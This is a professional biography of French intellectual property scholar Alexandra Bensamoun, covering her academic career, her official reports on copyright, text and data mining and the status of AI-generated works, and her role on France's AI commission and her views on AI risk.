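# Alexandra Bensamoun: a professional biography of the French intellectual property and AI law scholar

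## Who is Alexandra Bensamoun, and how did she become a professor of intellectual property law?

Alexandra Bensamoun is a French legal scholar who specialises in copyright and digital law. She is a professor of private law at Université Paris-Saclay and one of a few academics whom the French Ministry of Culture consults when a new technology raises questions for copyright law. She is publicly known mainly for her official reports on artificial intelligence and her seat on the government's AI commission in 2023 and 2024. For more than a decade before that, she worked on *droit d'auteur*, French copyright law, which centres on the author and gives exclusive rights over any use of an original work. She asked how much of that law Parliament should write down when technology changes, and how much it should leave to the courts.

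### From Paris-Sud to Rennes and back

The fullest account of Bensamoun's career is Université Paris-Saclay's portrait *Alexandra Bensamoun* (2025), which quotes her at length. After a course at Sciences Po, the Paris school of political science, she began a law degree in 1994 at Université Paris-Sud, which has since become Paris-Saclay. She took a second-year master's in intellectual property and digital law and stayed for a doctorate, which she completed in 2005.

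Paris-Sud hired her in 2007 as a *maître de conférences*, or lecturer, the lower of the two main permanent ranks in French universities. She joined CERDI, the university's research centre for intellectual property law. In 2010 she defended her habilitation (HDR), the qualification above the doctorate that allows an academic to supervise doctoral research. A habilitation can lead to a professorship but does not confer one, and in 2011 she still signed her articles as a lecturer with the HDR and as CERDI's general secretary. She ran the centre from 2013 to 2016 and, by her own account, continued her predecessors' policy of active hiring, bringing in a new generation of researchers on doctoral and contract funding. In 2013 she was also elected to the university's research commission and its restricted academic council.

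Bensamoun was promoted to the upper rank, *professeur*, in 2016 and moved to Rennes, in Brittany, where she created a work-study programme in digital law. She returned in 2021 through Université Évry Paris-Saclay, a partner institution, and now does her research at CERDI and a second centre, the Léon Duguit. Her full title is professor of "private law and criminal sciences", the French universities' name for the whole discipline, which includes copyright.

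### The thesis: a conversation between Parliament and the courts

Bensamoun's doctoral thesis was *Essai sur le dialogue entre le législateur et le juge en droit d'auteur* (Essay on the dialogue between legislator and judge in copyright law). The university press at Aix-Marseille published it in 2008. Neither the university's portrait of her nor her own later citation of the thesis names her supervisor.

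The first half of the thesis describes a "harmonious dialogue" in which the legislator deliberately writes little and the judge completes the rule. Bensamoun identifies two ways of drafting such rules. One is to state the author's economic rights briefly and in general terms, so that they cover uses nobody had foreseen. The other is to use a "framework notion", a key term that the statute leaves undefined. The second half describes a "thwarted dialogue" in which judges break away from the legislator, using tools from general private law or reasoning specific to copyright. A third party then interferes with both the scope and the limits of the author's rights.

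The headings do not identify this third party, but her later writing suggests two possibilities. One is the European legislator, whose directives oblige the French Parliament to adopt rules it did not choose. The other is technology, since she described the entry of technical language into copyright statutes as an *immixtion* (interference), the same word as in the thesis heading.

That later text, *Le droit d'auteur appliqué aux nouvelles techniques* (Bensamoun, 2011), is a short article in *Quaderni*, a French journal on communication, technology and power. In it, Bensamoun compared Parliament, which legislates on some points of digital technology and holds back on others, to Janus, the two-faced Roman god. She thought Parliament was often right to hold back, arguing that the internet changes too quickly for a precise statute to stay accurate for long.

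Video games are her best example of judges applying copyright to new technology without a new statute. The French code describes the author's economic rights under just two headings, reproduction (making copies) and representation (bringing the work to the public). Courts read the two as covering every use, including rental, which the code never mentions. The code also does not define a protected "work of the mind". It gives an open list of examples and tells judges to disregard the work's genre, form of expression, merit and purpose. This allowed the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil and criminal court, to recognise copyright in original video games in 1986, in litigation over games by Atari and Williams Electronics. In 2009 the same court added that a game is a complex work and more than the software inside it. A Paris court likewise needed no new statute in 1996, when it held in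 two urgent rulings that digitising protected works and putting them on public web pages was an ordinary act of reproduction.

This openness favors authors. The code states their rights broadly but sets out the exceptions in a closed list, so a new use is covered by the author's rights unless Parliament decides otherwise. Bensamoun presents the imbalance as deliberate policy, in keeping with a law that protects creators. A reader who gives more weight to users' interests could accept her description of the method and still object to the method, because it lets judges adapt the law mostly in authors' favor.

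Bensamoun wanted Parliament to fill at least one gap in copyright law. French law lets people copy a work for private use, but for years it was unclear whether the copy they start from must be lawful. A case on this question reached the Cour de cassation less than two years after the first judgment, soon enough to influence a copyright bill then before Parliament. The court sent the case back to an appeal court in May 2006, but neither the appeal court nor the bill, which became law that August, settled the question. The Constitutional Council and the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, both seemed to favour requiring a lawful source, but Bensamoun wanted the requirement written into the statute. She pointed to Germany, where the private copying exception does not cover copies from a manifestly illegal source.

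This mattered because supporters of a "global licence", who wanted to legalise the sharing of music and films between internet users in return for payment to rights holders, relied on the private copying exception. If the source must be lawful, downloading a pirated file was never private copying and, in her view, the global licence loses its reason to exist. She wrote that the condition either exists or does not, and that Parliament should say which. The two positions can be reconciled. Leaving a term open works when the rest of the statute gives judges enough direction to interpret it, but on private copying Parliament had not made the political choice, and interpretation could not make up for that.

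Hosting providers, the companies that store what other people upload, raised a different difficulty because the main rule came from Brussels. Under a European directive of 2000, which France wrote into its own law in 2004, a host is liable for infringing material only if someone has properly notified it, it had the means to act, and it did nothing. It has no general duty to monitor uploads. Bensamoun complained that nobody could reliably say who counted as a host. Video-sharing sites and online marketplaces did far more than store files, and the courts' answers fluctuated. She looked favourably on a negotiated charter between rights holders and platforms, modelled on one that American companies had signed, under which platforms would filter uploads before they appeared. The idea had got nowhere in French copyright, but platforms and brand owners had signed such a charter on trade marks and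 counterfeiting in December 2009, and it went further than the law required. YouTube was also striking payment deals with French authors' societies in late 2010.

She was less pleased with Parliament when it did legislate. Since 1985 it has added software to copyright law, then digital locks on files, then penalties for breaking those locks. The drafting has grown longer and more technical, with terms such as interoperability and encryption, and she doubted that lawyers could follow it, let alone citizens. She rejected the defence that precise definitions make the law more predictable, because a definition doesn't help anyone who can't understand it. She added that these definitions only explain terms, whereas older detailed passages of the code served to protect authors. She also described Parliament's habit of handing technical problems to a new authority. Hadopi, the best known of these,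 sent warnings to subscribers whose connections had been used for piracy, whether by themselves or by others. The Constitutional Council refused to let it cut off anyone's internet access and reserved that decision for a judge.

### Adviser to the Ministry of Culture

The proposal for a hosting charter had passed through a committee of the Conseil supérieur de la propriété littéraire et artistique (CSPLA), the body that advises the French Minister of Culture on copyright. Bensamoun has done much of her public work there. The government set up the CSPLA in July 2000 to address the questions digital technology was raising for holders of copyright and related rights (the similar rights of performers, producers, broadcasters and press publishers), and to mediate between the interests involved. According to its *Rapport d'activité 2023*, the council has more than 100 members and is chaired by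 a senior member of the Conseil d'État. Forty organisations represent authors, performers, publishers, broadcasters, online services, consumers and others.

Bensamoun sits on the council as a qualified person (*personnalité qualifiée*), a member whom the minister appoints for expertise rather than to represent an industry or profession. Most of the ten such seats go to law professors. These members help choose the council's subjects and do much of the writing. Sometimes they chair a committee, whose report and draft opinion go to the full council for adoption. Sometimes one or two of them take on a "mission", in which they hear from the professions concerned and write a report under their own names. The council discusses a mission report, but the report represents only its writers' views. According to Lombard (2023), in *Bilan de l'activité du Conseil Supérieur de la Propriété Littéraire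 et Artistique*, a review for the ministry, nearly all the reports since 2016 have been mission reports. A mission report by Bensamoun therefore has official standing in that the ministry's council commissioned it, but it is not the position of the council or the government.

Lombard reports that some critics consider certain qualified persons partial because they have acted for or advised the societies that collect royalties for authors and other rights holders. He names nobody. He replies that people learn a field by working in it, and that most French copyright specialists have written an opinion for rights holders at some point. That is probably true, but it partly concedes the critics' point about where the expertise comes from. The pay for a mission is little more than symbolic, and since 2015 candidates have had to certify in writing that there is no ethical obstacle to their taking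 it.

The date of Bensamoun's first appointment is uncertain. Université Paris-Saclay mentions a reappointment in 2018. Terms last three years, so if she had served one full term by then, she was first appointed around 2015. The minister renewed her appointment again on 18 October 2023. That term ended in October 2026, and it is unclear whether another followed.

Before the council turned to AI, Bensamoun led missions on two related subjects. *Alexandra Bensamoun*, an undated University of Geneva biography, lists them first among her work for the council. One was the liability of technical intermediaries, the hosting problem of her 2011 article. The other was the right of communication to the public, European law's rough equivalent of what the French code calls representation. Both subjects arise on large platforms. A site that itself communicates a film to the public needs the rights holders'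 permission beforehand, while a host can wait for a complaint. Whether a video-sharing service is communicating films or only hosting them determines who must look for infringements and who must negotiate a licence.

### Teaching and present roles

At Paris-Saclay she created and directs a master's in intellectual property and digital technologies with Université Laval in Quebec and the Autonomous University of Madrid. The students spend the first term together at the university's law faculty in Sceaux and the second in Quebec or Spain. They graduate with a French master's and an international LL.M., a postgraduate law degree. She also sits on the executive committee of DATAIA, the university's AI institute.

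Her other posts are mostly in copyright and cultural policy. According to the University of Geneva, she is vice-president of the French branch of ALAI, the international copyright association, and sits on the parent body's executive committee. She advises UNESCO on its 2005 convention on the diversity of cultural expressions, particularly as it applies online. Obvia, a Quebec research network on the effects of AI and digital technology, lists her as an associate member.

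In January 2025 she joined the scientific and strategic council of the legal publisher LexisNexis. According to LexisNexis (2025), the council's members advise management on strategy and on editorial and technological projects, and vouch for the quality of the firm's publications. The company has an interest in both sides of her subject because it publishes legal works and also sells an AI product, Lexis+ AI.

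From 2024 to 2025, Bensamoun took a year-long course in management and decision-making for senior officials at the Institut national du service public, the successor to the École nationale d'administration. In 2025 the Minister of Culture made her a *chevalière*, or knight, of the Ordre des Arts et des Lettres, a state honour for services to culture, and presented the medal in person.

The evidence for several of these roles is not recent. The latest dated confirmation of her professorship and her DATAIA and UNESCO roles is the university's April 2025 portrait, and the latest for her LexisNexis role is the January 2025 announcement. The pages that list her ALAI and Obvia roles are undated. She has continued to publish into 2026, with the third edition of *Droit de l'intelligence artificielle*, a 593-page treatise on AI law that she edits with the law professor Grégoire Loiseau.

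## How did she come to AI law, and what did she first argue about it?

Bensamoun came to AI through questions she was already working on: what counts as a work, who counts as its author and which copies need permission. Around the time she ran CERDI, she helped develop DATAIA, and she has sat on its executive committee since its creation. She told Université Paris-Saclay that working with specialists in the hard sciences introduced her to interdisciplinary approaches that "greatly enhanced my legal analyses of AI".

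In 2017 she and Grégoire Loiseau wrote two articles for the law journal *Dalloz IP/IT* on how AI could fit into the general law and into certain specialised fields. In 2019 they brought out the first edition of *Droit de l'intelligence artificielle*, which Université Paris-Saclay describes as one of the first comprehensive French-language summaries of AI law. It is a collective work with chapters on different branches of law, including one by M. Bacache on liability and insurance and one by Bensamoun on intellectual property. She drew on her chapter for her first official report on AI, which she finished soon afterwards.

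### The works that feed an AI system

Bensamoun and Farchy (2020), in *Mission intelligence artificielle et culture*, looked at both the works developers feed into an AI system and the legal status of its output. Joëlle Farchy is an economist at Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne, and Paul-François Schira of the Conseil d'État was their rapporteur. They completed the report for the CSPLA on 27 January 2020, before generative AI tools had reached the general public.

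One of Bensamoun and Farchy's examples was *Edmond de Belamy*, an image made with an algorithm that the French collective Obvious had trained on nearly 15,000 portraits from the fourteenth to the twentieth century. Christie's sold it for more than $430,000 in October 2018. If a portrait is still in copyright, training on it without the painter's permission might infringe the right of representation or the right of reproduction. Bensamoun and Farchy thought representation was a weak basis for a claim, since people can rarely recognise the source works in the result. Reproduction was a stronger one, because developers often copy works before a system analyses them.

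Some scholars reply that this copying is a mere technical step to extract information about a work's features, which copyright may not cover. Bensamoun and Farchy took the argument seriously, but the 2001 EU copyright directive gives authors control over any copy, direct or indirect, temporary or permanent, and does not distinguish technical copies from others. *Pelham*, a 2019 case on music sampling, supports the scholars' argument. The EU's Court of Justice held that a sample altered until listeners cannot recognise it is not a reproduction. Applied to AI, that reasoning could put training copies outside copyright altogether. Bensamoun and Farchy were wary of going so far, because *Pelham* concerned the related rights of record producers and because a training copy, unlike a sample, does not reach the public inside a new recording.

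None of the older exceptions fitted either. A company that copies works to build a product is not making private copies. The exception for temporary technical copies applies only if the copying serves a lawful use, and whether the use was lawful was the point in dispute. The research exception was optional for member states and poorly suited to the technology.

The 2019 directive therefore created two versions of a text and data mining exception. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and contracts cannot override this permission. Article 4 lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose, including commercial ones, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Rights holders can opt out of article 4 but not article 3, and for works online they must do so in a machine-readable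 form, such as metadata or a website's terms of use. Both articles cover only copying, so neither allows anyone to show the works to the public.

Bensamoun and Farchy reasoned that authors' rights must cover this kind of copying, since otherwise no exception would have been needed. But they doubted that the opt-out would work. Authors might have to declare their refusal in a central file, although copyright is supposed to arise without any formality. Two files of the same work might carry contradictory instructions. A search engine might refuse to list works whose owners had opted out, or rights holders might all opt out as a precaution. Bensamoun and Farchy preferred voluntary general licences, under which collecting societies would authorise mining across their members' works. Such licences still depend on an effective opt-out, because a company that can mine for free under article 4 has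 little reason to pay.

France then had to write the two articles into its own law. In June 2020 Bensamoun took on a second mission to prepare for this, with Yohann Bouquerel of the Conseil d'État as rapporteur, and they presented their report to the CSPLA on 15 December 2020. According to the Ministère de la Culture, they recommended that the statute state only the essential principles and leave the conditions to a decree. Her thesis had also favoured short statutes, but with the courts filling in the detail rather than the government. She and Bouquerel also invited researchers, heritage institutions and rights holders to draft a charter of good practice for article 3, under the CSPLA's supervision.

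They proposed three new tasks for Hadopi, the anti-piracy authority:

- monitoring and regulating the technical protection measures that affect mining;
- settling disputes about mining under article 3;
- following how the charter worked in practice.

The second task covered only research and heritage institutions, so a publisher and an AI company disputing a commercial opt-out would presumably still have had to go to court.

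### Who owns what comes out?

Bensamoun and Farchy see an easy case where a person makes creative choices and uses AI as a tool. Ordinary copyright applies to the output, however sophisticated the tool. They put *Edmond de Belamy* in this group. The hard case is an output with no author in the usual sense, such as when someone types "a lighthouse in a storm" into an image generator and keeps the first picture that appears. The developer may have rights in the software and the training database, but those rights do not extend to the picture.

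They saw practical reasons to protect AI output. Investors might want a return on what their systems produce. A singer who performs an AI-generated song would have no related right in the performance if the song were not legally a work. Without protection, people would also have a reason to hide their use of AI and sign the output themselves, since French law presumes that the person whose name appears on a work is its author.

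Copyright requires a creation, originality and an author. Some lawyers hold that creation takes a conscious mind, but Bensamoun and Farchy answered that judges have never checked for one, and that nobody classifies Van Gogh's paintings by his state of mind when he made them. Originality traditionally means the imprint of the author's personality. They suggested looking for it in the work itself through a sort of Turing test, so that a picture might qualify if it could pass for one made by a human. The author still had to be human. They rejected legal personality for AI systems, an idea the European Parliament had raised in 2017, partly because it would let producers escape responsibility for what their systems do.

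Their preferred candidate was the designer, meaning whoever shaped the trained model. The designer sets the system's limits, and the lighthouse might well look much the same whoever typed the words. Property law offers a possible basis, because the owner of a thing owns what it produces, as with a tree and its fruit. Sacem, the French society of music authors, composers and publishers, took this view. But the designer is hard to identify when one person writes the algorithm, another trains it and another selects the data. Designers also usually earn money from selling or licensing the system. And French authors have a moral right to object to changes to their work, so the designer might be able to stop the user from altering the lighthouse.

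Bensamoun and Farchy accepted giving the picture to users who make creative choices, but not to those who just press a button. The Cour de cassation held in 1983 that someone who supplies only an idea or a simple theme is not an author, and "a lighthouse in a storm" is hardly more than a theme. Giving the picture to every user would be simpler, because courts would no longer have to separate AI-assisted works from AI-generated ones. The user also decides what to publish and has often paid for the tool.

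Parliament could also name the owner, as Britain did in 1988 for computer-generated works with no human author. The British statute treats the person who made the "arrangements necessary" for the work as its author, and protects the work for 50 years from its making. For the lighthouse, that person could be the user or the company behind the generator. The only judgment to touch on the question, in 2006, did not settle it. Bensamoun and Farchy also objected that arranging for a work is not creating it, borrowing the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg's remark that the Sistine Chapel frescoes are Michelangelo's, not Pope Julius II's.

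They then considered new rights:

- **A special copyright** could follow the rules for software, which reduce moral rights to a minimum. It could also follow the rules for collective works, and the lighthouse would then belong to the person or company that published it under its own name. This would acknowledge how closely AI output resembles ordinary works, but the collective-work version finds an owner without finding an author.
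- **A right similar to a related right** could copy the rule for posthumous works, which rewards whoever publishes them after the normal term has run out. The user could then gain by publishing the lighthouse what he or she could not gain by claiming to be its author.
- **A *sui generis* right**, separate from copyright, could follow the EU's protection for database producers and go to the company that had invested substantially in the generator. It would be shorter and purely economic, and would leave copyright's own categories alone. But it would deny the kinship between AI output and traditional works, and nobody had yet shown that it was needed.

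The remaining option was to grant no exclusive right, so anyone could use the lighthouse. Its supporters argue that there is no human author to reward, that developers already earn money from the tool, and that a flood of protected machine output would weaken the position of human creators. Developers could still rely on contracts, trade secrets and unfair competition law. In reply, Bensamoun and Farchy raised the problems of performers, investment and concealment, but conceded that the investment argument needed economic evidence.

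They recommended waiting before legislating. Courts could apply existing copyright, with the looser reading of its conditions, and give the rights to the designer. If that proved inadequate, Parliament could create a special right within copyright, ideally as part of an international or at least a European solution. The Ministère de la Culture summarises the order of preference in the same way.

In an article she wrote alone that same winter, Bensamoun leaned toward the opposite view. The article, on AI-generated creations, appeared in *Le droit d'auteur sous toutes ses facettes* (2020), an issue of the Observatoire des politiques culturelles' journal *L'Observatoire*. She started from the "framework notion" of her thesis and thought that one such notion, "work of the mind", was probably flexible enough to include AI output. She also noted that the law protects anonymous works, and asked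 who could prove their originality if the proof had to come from the author's personality.

She hesitated over ownership. She thought that a user who only triggers the process and picks a result leaves no trace of creative freedom. Naming the designer as owner raised too many questions, such as when protection would begin and what would happen to pictures the system made after the designer's death. She concluded that a special right would probably be better, but accepted that the legislator might choose no protection at all. In the joint report, she and Farchy had been willing to leave some of these difficulties to the courts.

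### The 2026 method

Bensamoun returned to the question as chair of a later CSPLA mission, with the law lecturer Julie Groffe-Charrier as rapporteur. They presented their conclusions on 9 July 2026 in *Rapport de mission relatif au statut des productions de l'intelligence artificielle* (Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier, 2026).

Works made without AI raise no new issue. When a person uses AI but keeps an active role in the creative process, Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier call the result a "hybrid production". A hybrid production that meets the ordinary test of originality becomes a "hybrid creation", which copyright protects. A "synthetic production" involves no significant human contribution and falls outside copyright.

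To tell them apart, they adapt *Painer*, a 2011 judgment in which the Court of Justice considered when a photographer makes creative choices. A person using AI can make such choices before generation, through the design, the settings or a detailed prompt; during generation, by steering successive versions; or afterwards, by selecting the result, retouching it or building it into a larger work. Creative direction at any of these stages is enough, but it must be visible in the finished object. A court can also ask whether any other user giving equally generic instructions would have got a result with no distinctive expression of its own.

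The lighthouse picture fails this test because the instruction was generic and the user kept the raw result. It is therefore synthetic, and nobody owns it. If the user had reworked the composition over many versions or repainted part of it, the picture could have become a hybrid creation.

The lawyer Wery (2026), in *Créer avec l'IA*, a summary of the report, points out that AI is far more autonomous and unpredictable than a camera. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier answer that copyright has always had room for chance, as long as the person directs it rather than merely accepting it. Their answer is persuasive in principle, but judges will find it hard to apply when a user has run hundreds of versions and kept one, because that selection can be creative or little more than stopping at a picture the user likes.

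Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier's new position departs from the 2020 report more than they suggest. They describe that report as having explored several routes without choosing between them, but it favoured the designer. They now reject the special copyright and the *sui generis* right, and refuse to protect a result merely because it looks like a work. They point to recent case law, especially *Mio/Konektra*, a December 2025 Court of Justice judgment on originality, and to experience with generative AI, which has shown how much people often contribute.

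Most of the difficulty now lies in proof. Under their approach, anyone who contests protection must first produce concrete signs that a machine made the decisive choices. The person claiming copyright must then show that those choices were their own. Two German courts have reasoned similarly. In December 2025 a Frankfurt court dismissed a challenge based only on an abstract probability of AI use, and in April 2026 the appeal court in Düsseldorf refused protection to a claimant who had said nothing about their creative choices. The problem of concealment that Bensamoun and Farchy had raised remains, because someone who signs AI output as their own work still benefits from the presumption of authorship until a challenger finds evidence. The AI Act's requirement to mark AI content may help.

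They think synthetic output belongs in the public domain, which gives publishers and producers a reason to keep people involved, since only human or hybrid work brings them exclusive rights. They also consider a flat fee on public uses of synthetic content, paid into a fund for creators. The fee would be meant to make such content less attractive, not to pay for training data. They leave it as an idea for the future because it would depend on distributors admitting that they had used AI.

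An output that nobody owns can still infringe someone else's copyright if it derives from an earlier work and recognisably reproduces that work's original elements. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier treat a technique or an artistic movement as free for anyone to use, but think copyright can protect an artist's own style once it takes the form of identifiable elements, such as a character or a fictional world. Where copyright does not apply, the artist may be able to sue for parasitism, the French tort of exploiting another's efforts or investment, but must identify a specific economic value that the output has taken.

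## What did she do on France's AI commission, and what are her views on AI risk?

Bensamoun had been writing about AI law for six years when she joined the French government's AI committee. Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up the fifteen-member group on 19 September 2023 and gave it six months to propose changes to France's AI strategy. The prime minister's office called it a committee on generative AI in its press release, *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (Hôtel de Matignon, 2023). It later took the name Commission de l'intelligence artificielle (the AI commission). Its co-chairs were Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, and Philippe Aghion, an economist who studies innovation.

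The members met weekly with fifteen rapporteurs. They heard some 600 experts and interested parties, and about 7,000 people took part in a public consultation. In mid-March 2024 they gave President Emmanuel Macron their report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France*. According to the Artificial Intelligence Commission's summary, *Our AI* (2024), the members gave their "general approval" to the text, which represents a majority consensus. Bensamoun may therefore not have agreed with every line of it.

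### What the commission recommended

Most of the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's report, published in English as *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024), is about the economy. The members warned that France and Europe were falling behind the United States and China. They estimated that AI could add between €250 billion and €420 billion to French annual output after ten years. To achieve this, they wanted about €5 billion a year of public money for five years and a €10 billion investment fund that would draw mainly on private capital. They also proposed a tax credit for companies that rent computing power in France, at least twice as much funding for public AI research, and easier access to health data.

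On copyright, the commission began with article 4 of the 2019 directive, the text and data mining exception open to companies. The commission considered it proven that developers had trained generative models on databases containing pirated material, which the exception does not cover. French rights holders were also opting out in growing numbers. Opting out could give them bargaining power, but the commission worried that models would have too little French content and produce stereotyped, mediocre results.

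The commission proposed transparency as the answer to both problems. Rights holders who don't know what a developer has used cannot check whether the copy was lawful, and have little basis for choosing between an opt-out and a licence. The commission wanted developers to disclose that they had used protected works and to name a body that could give rights holders the details. Where confidentiality mattered, only people with an interest in the information would receive it. The AI Act's transparency duty covers general-purpose models but not specialised ones, and the commission wanted the authorities to review that limit regularly. It also called for clear labels on AI-generated content, reasoning that consumers have a right to know how a cultural product was made, as they do with food.

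The commission also proposed a platform to connect AI developers with holders of cultural archives. The national library, the Ministry of Culture and the Institut national de l'audiovisuel (INA), which keeps France's radio and television archive, could act as trusted intermediaries. INA's legal deposit alone holds nearly 48 petabytes of material. Developers could not use it freely, because much of it is still protected and France has international commitments to respect. The platform could record opt-outs and rights holders' licensing terms. The commission noted that a large collection can add a great deal to a model even though a single work may add very little, which is an argument for negotiating collectively.

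The commission thought AI gave artists a new material to work with and did not threaten originality itself. But the incomes of translators, dubbing actors and photographers were already exposed, and the commission feared the loss of the small supplementary jobs that support people at the start of a creative career. It recommended AI training for the creative professions and help for smaller cultural and media companies, so that large groups would not take all the gains.

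### "The only jurist"

Bensamoun spoke about the commission's work on 6 June 2024, at a hearing on AI and intellectual property held by Paris city councillors and officials. The record of the hearing, Ville de Paris' *L'IA et la propriété intellectuelle* (2024), quotes her as saying that she was the commission's only jurist and the only member with a feel for culture, information, media and democracy. She called the commission much more an economic and industrial committee than a cross-cutting one, and said that the Ministry of the Economy had run it. She added that things had not always been simple, but that a lot of explaining and discussion had led to a very balanced report.

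The membership list mostly supports her. She was the only member the prime minister's office identified by a legal post, and the only one with a post connected to culture, as a qualified person on the CSPLA. The list gives positions rather than degrees, so another member may have studied law. Her claim about democracy is weaker, because Martin Tisné co-founded the Open Government Partnership, which promotes transparency in government, and the trade unionist Franca Salis-Madinier's responsibilities included protecting whistleblowers.

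Industry was well represented. Five of the commission's fifteen members held posts at Google, Meta, Mistral, Dassault Systèmes and the sports retailer Decathlon. The budget also favors industry. The four recommendations that deal most directly with culture and copyright would cost €115 million over five years, out of about €27 billion, while semiconductors alone would get €7.7 billion. Spending is an imperfect measure of the commission's priorities, though, since a disclosure rule, unlike a chip industry, costs the state almost nothing.

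The co-chairs' own priorities are better evidence. *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024) records their appearance on 26 March 2024 before OPECST, the French Parliament's office for assessing science and technology. Bouverot singled out seven of the 25 recommendations as especially important. The one on culture was to get French material into training data so that English-language culture would not dominate the models. She turned to authors' rights after a senator raised the protection of artists, and supported both transparency and a platform for collective negotiation.

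Bensamoun told the Paris hearing that the report reaffirmed three principles: authorisation, payment and transparency. That is a generous summary, because although one of the report's 25 recommendations is devoted to transparency, none would require payment, which does appear in the commission's reasoning. On authorisation, the commission accepted that under article 4 a company needs permission only once the rights holder has opted out.

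### Her views on risk, as of June 2024

The commission called its first chapter "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it", and Bensamoun used the same phrase in Paris. She told the councillors that AI is not a person, will not solve all our difficulties and will not put an end to humanity. She dismissed promises of happiness for all as angelic talk. She was also impatient with talk of existential risk, which she said people had used at an AI summit in London to justify stopping AI. She presumably meant the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, although the city's record links to a trade conference with a similar name.

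She went further than the commission. Its members wrote that *today's* AI would not lead to the end of humanity, and they expected machines to overtake humans gradually in more and more areas. Bensamoun set no time limit on her prediction, and she gave the hearing no argument for it beyond classing the opposite view among the extreme positions and "fantasies" that people should leave behind.

Bensamoun argued for a different order of priorities. She said AI was already affecting people's rights over their image, voice, property and personal data, and that the state has a duty to enforce these fundamental rights now. Her examples included videos in which the late Michael Jackson appears to sing a song by The Weeknd, and a fake duet between The Weeknd and Drake that platforms soon took down. She also cited Scarlett Johansson, who had refused to lend her voice to OpenAI and then heard a very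 similar one in the company's product. Bensamoun said an AI system had processed Johansson's voice, but OpenAI said it had hired a different actress.

This is a reasonable case for acting on present harms, but it doesn't show that the larger risks aren't real. A government can protect singers' voices and also test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The two compete only if attention or money is short, which she did not claim.

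She applied the same "neither demon nor idol" approach to work and education. She expected some jobs to disappear, as was already happening in culture, but thought AI would more often take over particular tasks. She worried that if AI does the work that law and consulting firms now give to trainees, the next generation may never learn the profession. She wanted AI education for everyone, from nursery school to retirement homes. For example, a teacher could show a three-year-old a realistic picture of a flying elephant and talk about why it isn't true. The child would begin to learn that generative AI produces what is probable, which may not be true.

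### Regulation and innovation

Bensamoun said that setting regulation against innovation was like setting glasses against shoes, because neither can replace the other. In her view, everyone wants European companies to prosper and also wants to preserve European values. She did not want Europe to discover in fifteen years that it should have regulated AI, as she thought had happened with social networks.

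A few minutes later she offered a second comparison, which fits less well. She said companies had lobbied hard against the AI Act because a driver arrives later when the speed limit is 30 km/h than when it is 70. In saying so, she conceded that rules slow some companies down. Her position makes more sense as a claim that the delay is worth it than as a claim that regulation and innovation are unrelated.

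She presented the AI Act as a pyramid, with stricter rules for riskier uses. At the base are uses such as spam filters, which remain subject to existing law and perhaps a voluntary code of conduct. At the top are uses that the EU bans, such as social scoring and subliminal manipulation. The Act also generally bans real-time facial recognition in public places but allows it when strictly necessary for security, an exception she found understandable. In between are high-risk systems in fields such as education, justice, recruitment and public services. Providers must show that these systems comply before putting them on the European market, wherever they come from. She told the councillors that the city would probably use such systems.

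Her pyramid left out a category that matters for the argument about existential risk, the most powerful general-purpose models. The Act treats these models as carrying "systemic risk" and places extra duties on them, and its preamble mentions biological weapons and problems of human control among the dangers. The other speaker at the hearing, the lawyer Thaima Samman, did mention this category and said it depends on computing power. European legislators had therefore already made some provision for risks that Bensamoun preferred not to look for.

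In the discussion, Émile Meunier, a Green councillor, asked whether intellectual property needed rethinking because of AI, pointing out that writers draw on authors they admire without paying them. Bensamoun replied that technology had always clashed with creative work, and that copyright itself grew out of the printing press. France abolished royal privileges in August 1789 and created authors' exclusive rights in 1791 and 1793 so that writers and artists could live independently of the state and of patrons. European and international texts now protect copyright as a form of property, and she thought that abandoning it would let the state or the rich steer culture.

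That is a strong reply to anyone who wants to abolish copyright, but a weaker one to Meunier, who was also asking how far the right should extend. Legislators can limit property rights, and Bensamoun herself cited the text and data mining exception as an example of copyright adapting to technology.

Meunier also asked whether other countries would copy the AI Act, as many had copied the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR. Bensamoun was optimistic. She had just returned from a UNESCO mission to Canada, where the government's AI bill followed the European approach, according to a document accompanying the bill. The bill lapsed in January 2025.

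### Samman's emphasis

Samman, who practises in Paris and Brussels and had spent ten years at Microsoft, said she mostly agreed with Bensamoun. But she started from the industry's supply chain: Nvidia's chips, then the American and Chinese cloud companies, then data, and finally the applications in which France is strong. She thought rights and innovation were compatible only if rule-makers understood both.

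She was more worried than Bensamoun about excessive caution. She argued that AI cannot exist without access to data, and that data protection authorities were so preoccupied with restricting access that they neglected the GDPR's own risk-based approach. She thought the law should accept a tolerable level of risk, as people do when they board a plane, and compensate those who suffer harm. She also said it would be hard to pay rights holders, because each piece of data makes up a tiny part of a model and there is no obvious way to price it. She was less sure than Bensamoun that the AI Act would work.

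Bensamoun and Samman barely differed on existential risk. Samman ended by saying that AI could never replace human intelligence, and she did not defend the view that Bensamoun had dismissed, so the councillors heard nobody argue for it.

### The counter-report

Critics of the AI commission argue that it neglected serious risks in a counter-report, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* (AI: our fears for France), whose title parodies that of the commission's report. They also say, correctly, that the commission confused two open letters. The commission described a declaration from spring 2023 that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear conflict. This matches a one-sentence statement published that May by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. But the commission's footnote cites a March letter by the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month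 pause in training the most powerful systems. The error matters a little, because a person can take the risk of extinction seriously without supporting a pause.

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission said that people should not be afraid of AI but should be vigilant. It listed "critical emergent behavior" among the systemic risks, but called an existential threat to humanity a hypothetical prospect that should not dominate policy. It proposed a World AI Organization with the power to set binding standards. It also called for France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems, but set aside only €15 million over five years for evaluation.

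The critics' best argument is that the commission based its reassurance on the models of the time. Its members noted that no AI could yet outdo humans at every task. They also thought that generative AI made biological weapons no easier to produce than an online search did, citing a RAND Corporation study from early 2024. Since the commission itself expected rapid progress, these observations could not stay reassuring for long.

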